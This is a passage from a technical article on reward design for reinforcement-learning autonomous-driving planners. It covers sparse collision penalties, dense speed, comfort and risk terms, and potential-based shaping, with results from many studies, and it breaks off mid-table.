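Dividing all rewards by a million doesn't help, because it shrinks the noise and the useful signal equally. A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, a prediction of the return, as PPO does with its critic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only replaces the problem with that of estimating the baseline, which has to be learned from the same few crashes. They add that the first crash comes after 1/p drives on average, so no algorithm that maximizes the average return can manage with fewer drives. The argument is somewhat too pessimistic about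 critics. A good critic could learn from common, less dangerous situations that a closing gap is bad, and so predict a crash before it happens, though it would still need some crashes to learn how bad a closing gap is.

The variance also grows with the number of steps T. The paper's main example is a double merge, where cars enter a short stretch of road from both sides and some have to cross over. At ten decisions per second, one attempt takes about 250 steps. The researchers split the decision into levels, such as whether to change lanes and which vehicles to let through, and scored the lower-level choices over two or three seconds, which reduced T to 20 to 30.

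The researchers took the crash penalty out of the reward. The learned policy chooses a desired speed, a position across the road and which vehicles to give way to. A conventional optimizer then looks for a trajectory that fits these choices and rejects any that comes too close to another vehicle's predicted path, so safety depends on how accurate the predictions are. The researchers tested this on the double merge with proprietary software and call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

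A planner can still learn to crash less while crashes are common. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), three PPO drivers with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 3.0 on collisions and on leaving the road collided in 4.4, 0.5 and 0.0 percent of runs. Success rose from 95.6 to 99.8 percent, so the most cautious driver was not avoiding collisions simply by staying parked. These weights are modest, but a rate that rounds to 0.0 percent can still be as high as one collision in 2,000 runs. Feng, Sun and colleagues report in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that average American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles. The variance problem becomes severe somewhere between those two levels.

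### Getting more out of rare events

The direct remedy is more driving, through larger batches or longer training. Averaging over n drives divides the standard deviation by √n, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the drives. One of the two Tartu planners trained on 630 years of simulated driving. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 110 million miles, in which a planner as safe as the average American driver would crash some 200 times. More driving doesn't help with traffic that the planner never meets. Distelzweig and colleagues trained planners for 100 billion steps with reward terms only for the goal, collisions and leaving the road. These planners rarely collided with copies of themselves, but their low collision rate did not carry over to traffic that follows a simple car-following rule.

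A designer can instead make dangerous scenes more common in training. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which recorded scenes would lead an existing planner to a collision or near miss. They then trained planners on all scenes, the most dangerous 10 percent, or the most dangerous 1 percent. They counted a drive as a failure if the vehicle collided or left the road, and they measured progress as the distance covered relative to the human driver.

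| Training scenes | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95% |
| Hardest 10% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Hardest 1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 75% |

Concentrating training on the hardest 10 percent of scenes reduced failures everywhere, but concentrating it further undid the gain. Progress along the route seems to have fallen at every level of concentration, though it varied widely between training runs. A planner that sees mostly dangerous scenes may well learn to drive too cautiously in ordinary ones, particularly if it can't tell the two apart at the start. The reward also had no term for progress, and adding a small one recovered much of the lost distance with little harm to safety.

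This reward, however, penalized the car whenever it was within a meter of another vehicle, and the penalty grew as the car got closer, so the reward was not sparse. When the researchers replaced it with −1 for each safety event, the planner had more safety events. The experiment therefore supports training on dangerous scenes, but it doesn't show that a sparse reward is enough for such training.

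The supply of recorded scenes is limited, so some researchers generate dangerous ones. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from the moment of a collision and works backwards to compute how the vehicles could have got there, so every scene contains a crash to avoid. Agents trained on these scenes drove more safely. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) begins its episodes in critical situations for the same reason, though its purpose is to test automated cars.

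Feng and colleagues trained the eight vehicles nearest to an automated car to make it crash, with a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Ordinary PPO never made progress. The same algorithm learned the task when they discarded the 99.3 percent of steps in which a crash was not a real possibility.

Liu and Feng (2024) give the theory behind this in the published version of their article. If uneventful data contributes nothing to the gradient on average, removing it reduces the noise without changing the average. Under a further assumption, which holds roughly at the start of training, the fraction of the variance that remains is no larger than the fraction of the data that remains. They also note that the problem gets worse as a planner improves, because a safer planner produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

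The condition fits traffic that is rewarded only for crashes. It fits a planner less well, because a planner learns to make progress and drive comfortably from uneventful steps. In the 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng argue that training needs near misses in which the car escaped as well as crashes, because crashes alone give the planner penalties to learn from but no examples of what to do instead.

Human driving data can give a policy examples of successful maneuvers from the start of training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained their double-merge policy to imitate human drivers before using reinforcement learning, so it did not have to discover merging by chance. Lu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning throughout training. They compared three planners trained on the hardest 10 percent of scenes. On the hardest 1 percent, the combined planner failed in 2.6 percent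 of drives, compared with 4.3 percent for reinforcement learning alone and 5.8 percent for imitation alone.

Reducing collisions may not take many recordings of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy also drive the other vehicles. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the at-fault collision rate from 28.9 to 16.8 percent in traffic controlled by a car-following rule, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 percent. Training on 1,000 maps without human data gave a rate of 5.8 percent, so variety in the training scenes mattered more.

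### Driving around the stop line

A planner can also avoid an event as the program defines it without doing what the designer wanted, as happened in the Tartu study. The planners trained by self-play on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode put 32 vehicles into a square 200 meters wide, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians on fixed paths, and ran for 20 to 40 seconds. Traffic lights appeared as colored lines across the road, and a car that touched a red line received a fixed penalty. When the researchers tested the planners on CARLA's routes, the planners ran many red lights. The researchers watched recordings of 110 violations by one planner.

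In about 16 percent of these violations, the planner was reward hacking. The stop line spans only the lane that enters the intersection, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and crossed on red, avoiding the penalty. This is more dangerous than running the light in the proper lane. The other 84 percent occurred because training and CARLA define a violation differently. The car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which was legal in training, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the intersection when the light changes.

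The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red. That would close the gap at the end of the line, but it could also penalize a car that entered on green and is still clearing the intersection, so the program would have to record the color of the light when the car entered. A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a loophole in its reward. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system that the researchers were trying to reproduce, ran very few red lights even though, as far as they know, it treated traffic lights in a very similar way.

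The stop-sign failures have a different cause. The researchers gave no penalty for crossing stop or yield lines because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish between the two signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations on CARLA's routes, 62 percent happened when the car had nobody to yield to. In 24 percent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

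The researchers tested whether the planner used stop lines by setting up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59 percent of them the car on the main road yielded, even though it had the right of way. Hiding the stop lines from the planner changed the outcome of only one encounter. The collision penalty had taught the cars to avoid each other, but it did not depend on which car went first. A reward term for yielding would require a program that detects whether a car has yielded, and the researchers have not yet found a general way to write one.

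## Rewarding speed, comfort and distance at every step

A program that detects yielding is hard to write, but a simulator can easily measure at every step how close the turning car comes to oncoming traffic, how fast it drives and how hard it accelerates. Most published driving rewards use several of these measurements.

### The usual formulas

The table gives a typical unweighted formula for each term. The car has speed $v$, target speed $v^*$ and top speed $v_{\max}$, and covers a distance $\Delta s$ along its route in a step of length $\Delta t$. Its acceleration is $a$ and its jerk is $j$. It is a distance $y$ from the center of a lane of width $w$, and its heading differs from the lane's by the angle $\varphi$. TTC is the time to collision. The headway $h$ is the time the car needs to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead at its current speed, and $h_0$ is the shortest headway the designer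 considers safe.

| Term | Reward per step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | $v/v_{\max}$ | guidance |
| Target speed | $1-\lvert v-v^*\rvert/v_{\max}$ | guidance |
| Progress along the route | $\Delta s/(v_{\max}\,\Delta t)$ | outcome |
| Time to collision | $-1/\mathrm{TTC}$ below a threshold, otherwise 0 | guidance, except for near misses |
| Headway | $-\max(0,\,1-h/h_0)$ | guidance, except for near misses |
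| Acceleration | $-a^2$ | outcome |
| Jerk | $-\lvert j\rvert/j_{\max}$ | outcome |
| Lane position | $-\lvert y\rvert/w$ | guidance |
| Heading | $-\lvert\varphi\rvert$ | guidance |

A reward for speed gets a car moving, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that the car can collect it while driving away from its destination. Rewarding progress along the route avoids this. Straight-line distance to the destination is a poor substitute, because a road can lead away from the destination before it leads toward it.

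Small details of a reward formula can change which speed earns the most reward. Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro (2021), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty*, reward $v$ up to the speed limit and $v-(v-v_{\text{limit}})^2$ above it, but never less than zero. The reward peaks at 0.5 m/s above the limit, not at the limit as the formula might suggest, because a small excess adds more through $v$ than the squared term subtracts.

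To measure risk, the review prefers time to collision over headway, because a very short time to collision always requires a quick reaction, while a short headway may not. But if a car follows 5 meters behind another and both travel at 20 m/s, the time to collision is infinite and the headway is only 0.25 seconds, so only the headway term would discourage this tailgating.

Squaring the acceleration also makes the total penalty larger for harder braking over the same change in speed. A car that brakes from 14 m/s to a stop takes 7 seconds at 2 m/s² and 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s². A penalty proportional to acceleration adds up to the same total for both stops, because the total depends only on the change in speed. PufferDrive's default comfort term has this weakness. If the acceleration is squared, the total is twice as large for the harder stop. A penalty proportional to jerk is also larger for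 the harder stop, because the acceleration has to rise and fall twice as far.

Lane terms are guidance, but designers find them hard to omit. Jaeger and colleagues report that without a penalty for distance from the lane center, their planner still learned to drive but used the whole road surface instead of keeping to lanes. On nuPlan they don't penalize the first half meter from the center, because a car sometimes has to move over for parked vehicles.

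A per-step reward can replace a completion bonus. In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a car has to change lanes before its own lane ends. The reward penalizes deviation from a target speed, lateral offset, heading error, jerk and fast steering. It also adds 1 for every step the car spends in the target lane, so a car that finishes the lane change 50 steps earlier collects 50 more.

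### Why feedback at every step helps

If the turning car pulls out at step 20 and crashes at step 50, a collision penalty arrives thirty steps after the mistake, while a time-to-collision penalty starts soon after step 20. If the car brakes and the danger passes, the time-to-collision penalty stops, so braking is also credited within a few steps. A near miss earns a lower return than a turn with plenty of room, so the planner can learn even from drives without a collision.

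Jaeger and colleagues, who favor simple rewards, agree that dense feedback makes it easier to work out which action deserves the credit. Their survey of earlier work found that simple rewards had worked on empty roads, but researchers reported that they gave too little feedback among other moving vehicles.

Comfort depends on continuous terms more than the other outcomes do, because an unpleasant ride often contains no event that a program could detect. The designer can create an event by setting a threshold, such as the left turn's limit of 3 m/s², but then a car that repeatedly accelerates and brakes at 2.9 m/s² receives no penalty.

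The threshold is also hard to choose. Jaeger and colleagues set six comfort limits in CARLA, and exceeding one reduces the planner's reward for the next 500 steps. They had no human reference values for CARLA's vehicle physics, so they chose loose limits that the planner could meet, including braking of up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. For nuPlan, where they could use limits derived from human driving, the braking limit is about 4 m/s².

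### Driving past the turn

The speed term in the left-turn example makes missing the turn the best policy. A car that drives straight on at the speed limit collects 0.01 per step for all 200 steps, a return of 2.0. A car that completes the turn gets 1.5, because its episode ends when it arrives.

Discounting doesn't necessarily fix this. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving past is worth 0.87 and completing the turn in 100 steps is worth 0.69. A completion reward above 1.5 would make the turn better in a 20-second episode, but extending the episode to 60 seconds raises the return for driving past to 6.0.

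Rewarding progress along the route instead of speed is more robust. The route through the turn has a fixed length, so the car can earn at most 0.5 from progress, and it earns the full amount only by completing the turn. Another remedy is to continue the per-step reward after arrival. *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, gives a one-time bonus for reaching the goal but doesn't end the episode there. It also divides the per-step driving-quality reward by the episode length of 110 steps, so that reward adds up to at most 1.

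Progress still trades off against safety. In *CAR-VLA* (2026), reinforcement learning with a basic reward raised a planner's progress score from 86.3 to 93.5. It lowered the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 98.6 to 97.1, the time-to-collision score from 98.0 to 96.7, and the overall score by 1.3 points. Adding a term for the geometry of the trajectory's end restored most of the lost safety but removed most of the extra progress.

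### Waiting at green lights

Roach's reward produced a stranger failure. As *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) defines it, the reward for an ordinary step is

$$r = 1-\frac{|v-v^*|}{6}-0.5\,|y|-|\varphi|-c$$

with speeds in m/s, the offset $y$ in meters and the heading error $\varphi$ in radians. The last term, $c$, is 0.1 if the steering changed by more than a small amount and 0 otherwise. The target speed $v^*$ is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to 0 as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light.

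At a red light the target speed is 0, so a car standing in its lane gets the full reward of 1 at every step. When the light turns green, the target jumps to 6 m/s and a standing car earns 0. Driving across at 6 m/s would again earn 1 per step, but it risks a crash, which brings a penalty of 1 plus the car's speed and ends the episode. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays put loses a few seconds of reward and then gets the full amount again.

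Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes an endless stream of full rewards worth 100. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and a traffic light alternates between 30 seconds of red and 10 seconds of green. If the car arrives with two seconds of green left, waiting forever is worth about 79, so a policy early in training with more than roughly a 20 percent chance of crashing in the junction gets a higher expected return by waiting. If the car arrives with all 10 seconds of green left, waiting is worth only about 35.

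After about two million training steps, their planner waited at green lights. Many training runs eventually got past this, but some of the habit remained. One fully trained planner slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it, presumably because slowing down improved its chance of catching the next red. Roach's rule, which ends the episode after 90 seconds of standing still, did not prevent either behavior. A reward for progress would have prevented both, because a car standing at a red light makes no progress either.

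### Target speeds from simple rules

In Roach, a hand-written program sets the target speed using the hazard detector from CARLA's built-in autopilot. The planner inherits that program's mistakes. On multi-lane freeways, Roach slows down for vehicles in neighboring lanes because the detector counted them as obstacles during training. It also tends to collide after right turns, where the detector's cone of about 40 degrees misses vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

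Roach's developers acknowledge both problems and suggest a better detector or a reward that doesn't need one. The rule also limits how good the planner can become. For example, if the detector wrongly reduces the target speed to 3 m/s and the planner correctly keeps driving at 6 m/s, its speed reward drops from 1 to 0.5.

Think2Drive, another CARLA planner, uses a similar rule. In the version that Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt, the target speed on a clear road is 80 percent of the speed limit. It falls linearly to zero as the distance to a vehicle ahead shrinks from 20.5 to 8 meters. With a limit of 50 km/h and a vehicle 14 meters ahead, the target speed is about 19 km/h, even if that vehicle is driving away at 50 km/h.

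Knox and colleagues call an earlier reward of this type "somewhat supervisory" because it teaches the planner how fast to drive in each situation. Training with such a reward resembles imitation learning, except that the planner imitates a simple program instead of a human driver. A fixed target speed doesn't depend on a detector, but it penalizes the car for slowing down correctly in heavy traffic or bad weather.

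### Staying behind slow vehicles

A continuous reward can also lead training into a local optimum, a policy that gets worse with any small change even though a very different policy would do much better. Following a slow vehicle is a common example. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a car behind two slow vehicles on a highway. The car could get out by dropping back to open a gap, changing lanes and then accelerating to 15 m/s.

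The reward combines a large weight on speed with small weights on lane position and steering, and subtracts 10 for an accident. Following at 10 m/s earns 0.16 per step, and driving freely at 15 m/s earns 0.97. Dropping back to 8 m/s reduces the reward to 0.11, so the first part of the maneuver looks like a mistake.

Discounting shrinks the later gain. The discount factor is 0.8 and the simulator runs at two steps per second, so a reward five seconds away counts for only 11 percent of its full value. If the car could change speed instantly, dropping back to 8 m/s would increase the total discounted reward only if the car was free within about six seconds.

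Soft Actor-Critic trained on this reward never got past the slow vehicles. It had no collisions, averaged 10.5 m/s and earned a reward of 21.3. The researchers then added demonstrations from a simple rule-based controller and kept the policy close to that controller's choices early in training. The new planner got past the slow vehicles in every test, again without collisions, averaged 12.6 m/s and earned 44.9. The controller itself had earned only 24.7, so the demonstrations did not need to be very good, as long as they showed the planner a maneuver it would not have found by small improvements.

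*SECRM-2D* (2024) describes a related problem when each lane has its own target speed. A car driving at 10 m/s in a lane with a target of 10 m/s receives no penalty. If it moves to a lane with a target of 15 m/s, it is 5 m/s too slow and is penalized until it catches up. The designers compensated with a larger one-time reward for changing to a faster lane, which added another weight to tune.

### A continuous penalty for risk

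Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, make the most detailed case for a continuous safety term. They start from a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. If waiting costs something at every step and only the crash itself counts as unsafe, a long enough wait becomes more expensive than hitting the obstacle. Their solution is to charge for dangerous proximity before any contact happens:

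$$P=\frac{1}{\big(1+(g_x/r_x)^{p_x}+(g_y/r_y)^{p_y}\big)^{4}}$$

Here $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the lengthwise and sideways gaps between two vehicles, which are zero when the vehicles touch, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the designer's desired clearances. The exponents $p_x$ and $p_y$ are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more. Suppose one car follows another, the desired clearance is 2 meters, and only the lengthwise part counts. The penalty is then 1 at contact, 0.78 at 1 meter, 0.06 at 2 meters and less than 0.001 at 3 meters.

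The researchers calculate this penalty twice, once with fixed clearances and once with clearances that depend on how the vehicles are moving. The second calculation adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for minimum safe distances. It assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the car behind accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s²:

$$r_x = v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{2b_{\text{ahead}}}$$

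Here $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a$ is the acceleration during that time, and $b$ and $b_{\text{ahead}}$ are the braking rates of the car and the vehicle ahead. The clearance is 3.5 meters if both drive at 3 m/s and 7.4 meters if both drive at 6 m/s.

For vehicles on crossing paths, as in the left turn, the second penalty instead uses time to collision, on the pessimistic assumption that both vehicles accelerate toward each other. The penalty is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. The reward subtracts half of each penalty and counts only the most dangerous vehicle nearby.

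The researchers tested the idea in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. The planner received a camera image and laser measurements and chose a target speed and a lateral position for a conventional trajectory planner to carry out. Training used seven intersections and testing used three others, with vehicles and obstacles filling 50, 75 or 100 percent of the available places. Both rewards in the table include progress, target speed, lane position, comfort and a penalty for collisions.

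| Traffic density | Risk penalty | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 75% | no | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 75% | yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 100% | no | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 100% | yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The risk penalty reduced collisions by 21 percentage points on average. The planner's average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell slightly in dense traffic, so slower driving does not explain the reduction. But the planner also left the road much more often, which offset about 40 to 55 percent of the reduction in collisions. It most likely swerved to avoid other vehicles, even though the penalty for leaving the road is as large as the penalty for a crash at top speed.

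The experiment supports adding a continuous safety term to a collision penalty. It doesn't test whether this elaborate formula works better than a simple penalty on time to collision. All the planners still crashed far too often for real traffic.

### The scale of a term

A reward term can measure the right quantity and still fail because its values are too large or too small. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) penalize the squared difference between a car's speed and its desired speed, with a weight of 0.5. A car that is 7 m/s too slow receives a penalty of 24.5 in one one-second step, more than the penalty of 20 for a collision. They found their weights by trial and error, and warn that too small a weight on speed leaves the car moving very slowly or standing still.

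Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, measured how much scaling matters. Their reward compares the planner at each step with a recorded human drive through the same scene:

$$r=\alpha_3\exp\!\left(-\alpha_1\frac{\delta}{\kappa+\epsilon}\right)+(1-\alpha_3)\exp\!\left(-\alpha_2\,|v-v_{\text{human}}|\right)$$

The first part depends on $\delta$, the distance between the car's position and the human's. Dividing by $\kappa$, the distance the human covered in that step, allows larger errors at higher speeds. If the human moved 1 meter, an error of 0.5 meters counts as 0.5, but if the human moved 0.1 meters, the same error counts as 5. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the human stands still, and the three $\alpha$ values set the strength and balance of the two parts. The exponential keeps each part between 0 and 1.

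The team trained planners with four versions of this reward and tested them on nuPlan, both with replayed traffic and with vehicles that react to the planner.

| Reward | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90.38 | 86.51 |
| Without the speed part | 87.44 | 84.92 |
| Inverse distance instead of the exponential | 84.87 | 82.74 |
| Raw distance, without normalization | 50.49 | 47.58 |

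With replayed traffic, removing the speed part lowered the score by 3 points, while using the raw distance lowered it by 40, even though the raw distance measures the same deviation from the same human drive. One possible reason is that the raw distance has no upper limit. *DriveMLP* ends an episode with a fixed penalty when the car strays too far from the recorded path, so a car that loses reward at every step may lose less in total by ending the episode early.

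## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

A car rewarded for speed collects more reward by driving past the turn than by taking it, because the reward for moving is never subtracted later. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) presents a form of guidance without this weakness. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) quotes a well-known failure from 1998. Two researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

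In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. When a step takes the car from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The car earns something by moving to a more promising situation and pays it back by returning.

### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

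Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the drive began. Every drive from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount. Every policy's average return shifts by that same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

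Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how that environment behaves.

In the left turn, a potential can replace the speed term. Let $\Phi$ be −0.5 times the fraction of the route remaining, so it rises from −0.5 at the start to 0 at the exit. The table compares undiscounted returns for drives without hard acceleration.

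| Drive | Events only | With the speed term | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the turn | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Crashes just before the exit | −C | 0.5 − C | 0.5 − C |
| Waits for all 200 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drives straight on at the limit | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The potential adds 0.5 to every drive. A car that drives straight on gets farther from the exit and loses reward at every step. When time runs out, its potential jumps to zero, which restores the lost reward, so its total equals that of the car that waited. Any positive C now ranks a crash below waiting, whereas the speed term required C above 0.5.

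Since every drive receives the same total, the benefit must come from the timing of the rewards. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the value of each situation under the best policy. A correct action would then score 0 on average and a mistake would immediately score below 0, so the planner could learn that it had pulled out too early without waiting for a crash. Nobody knows these values before training, but a rough estimate such as the remaining distance can help.

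Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for some basic learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of the values. Something similar holds for PPO. Shaping lowers the true value of each situation by $\Phi(s)$, and once the critic has learned this, the extra reward and the change in the critic's predictions cancel in $\delta_t$, so the guidance helps mainly while the critic is still inaccurate.

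The guarantee also limits what a potential can achieve. If a designer turns the lane-center penalty into a potential, the car is penalized once for moving a meter off center and gets the same amount back when it returns, but apart from small effects of discounting, it is not penalized for staying there. A potential would therefore not have fixed the problem Jaeger and colleagues saw when they removed the lane-center penalty and their planner used the whole road surface. A designer who wants the car to keep to its lane even when nothing else in the reward requires it has to include that preference in the reward for outcomes.

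### Conditions that are easy to break

Designers often forget to set the potential to zero when an episode ends. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this can reverse the planner's preferences. In the left turn, if C is 0.3 and the potential keeps its usual value at the end, a car that crashes just before the exit gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and a car that waits gets 0, so crashing is the better choice. With the potential set to zero, the car that crashes still gets 0.2, but the car that waits gets 0.5.

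The rule covers every kind of ending, including time limits. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because the sum of the shaping rewards then depends on the potential one step earlier. A state that ends one episode can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it.

Some researchers deliberately break this condition. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only reaching the goal earns a reward, setting the final potential to zero gives all unsuccessful episodes the same return. A car that has almost left the junction when time runs out gets the same return as one that never moved. The paper's method keeps the final potential, which credits partial progress but no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

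The discount factor in $F$ also has to match the one in the training algorithm. If the designer writes $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ but trains with $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference from the correct formula is

$$\big(\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)-\big(\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)=(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The planner in effect gets an extra reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ at every step. In the left turn, this is a penalty of up to 0.005 per step for being far from the exit, which encourages the car to hurry. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its LLM-written rewards omit the discount and so are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

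The correct formula can look wrong to a designer who inspects individual steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car waiting at the start of the left turn receives a reward of 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005 per step. Over a whole episode, this doesn't change the ranking of policies. Adding 0.5 to every potential except the final one, which stays at zero, would remove the reward for waiting, but the car would then lose 0.5 on its last step if it completed the turn.

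Adding a constant to the potential makes no difference in theory, but it can affect how well a neural network learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites experiments in which it measurably improved training. The theorem covers only which policies are best. It does not cover which policy a network reaches after a limited number of steps, and a poor potential can slow training even when it meets every condition.

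In self-play, the best policy for one car depends on what the others do, so the guarantee is instead that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no driver can do better by changing only its own. Grześ showed that this guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode.

### Ordering safety, target and comfort

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) builds the potential from a list of requirements. The designer labels each requirement as safety, target or comfort, and the method prioritizes them in that order. In the main example, a car has to complete a lap without touching the walls. The five comfort requirements are to stay near the center of the track, stay above a minimum speed, stay below a maximum speed, steer moderately and keep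 the controls smooth.

Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. The safety score $S$ is all-or-nothing, while the target score $G$ (here the fraction of the lap completed) and the comfort scores $c_1$ to $c_5$ are graded. For this task the potential is

$$\Psi = S + S\,G + S\,G\,(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4+c_5)$$

The multiplication enforces the priorities, so a car that touches a wall has a potential of 0 however comfortably it drives. A car at the start has a potential of 1, and a car that is halfway around with perfect comfort has 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4. The complete reward is 1 for reaching the target plus $\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)$ at each step, so the designer doesn't have to choose weights.

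The researchers trained planners with Soft Actor-Critic for a million steps on this task and on a second task, following another vehicle. They compared their reward with one written by experts and with two weighted sums of the requirements. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the car stayed safe and the share in which it also reached its target.

| Reward | Lap: safe | Lap: safe and completed | Following: safe | Following: safe and completed |
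|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 74% | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 99% | 69% | 74% | 73% |
| Weighted sum, safety weighted most | 96% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Hierarchical potential | 97% | 73% | 100% | 99% |

On the lap, the hierarchical potential did about as well as the weighted sums. When following another vehicle, it clearly beat them but only slightly beat the experts' reward. Two rewards derived from temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, did much worse on both tasks. The planners also drove real model race cars, alone and behind another vehicle.

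Berducci and colleagues then removed the comfort requirements to measure their effect. On the lap, including them raised the share of time with smooth control from 32 to 70 percent and the share below the maximum speed from 36 to 99 percent, but lowered the share above the minimum speed from 89 to 48 percent. In the following task, the car kept its minimum distance 55 percent of the time with the comfort requirements and 85 percent without them. Giving comfort requirements low priority keeps them from interfering with safety and the target, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between them.

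The paper states that its method preserves the best policy, but its experiments don't meet the conditions for this. The proof covers undiscounted episodes, but training used a discount factor of 0.99. The method also doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Even without discounting, a car that runs out of time halfway around with perfect comfort gets 4 − 1 = 3, while a car that completes the lap with the worst possible comfort scores at the finish gets 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. The original reward gives the first car 0 and the second car 1, so the method reverses their ranking.

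Keeping the guarantee would have defeated part of the purpose. The original reward is given only for reaching the target, so the best policy under it need not drive comfortably. The missing discount in effect adds $0.01\,\Psi(s')$ at every step, which directly rewards safety, progress and comfort. This probably explains some of the improvement in comfort. The method is better understood as a way to write a prioritized reward than as guidance that leaves the goal unchanged. A designer who wants both comfort and the guarantee could put comfort into the reward for outcomes and use a potential only for progress.

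### Withdrawing guidance during training

A designer can also use guidance of any form and remove it before training ends. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, the method of *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), reduces the influence of the guidance to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that an earlier attempt to convert arbitrary advice into a potential changed the best policy. Removing the guidance makes such a conversion unnecessary, but the planner must still unlearn any bad behavior it learned from the guidance, and it may fail if it has largely stopped trying new actions.

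Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, train a policy to drive cars and trucks in simulated highway traffic. They phase out the progress reward by multiplying it by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and strengthen the penalties for crashing or leaving the road by multiplying them by $1+1.69\rho$. The reward for reaching the goal gradually becomes stricter about speed and heading on arrival.

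| Event or term | Weight at the start | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|
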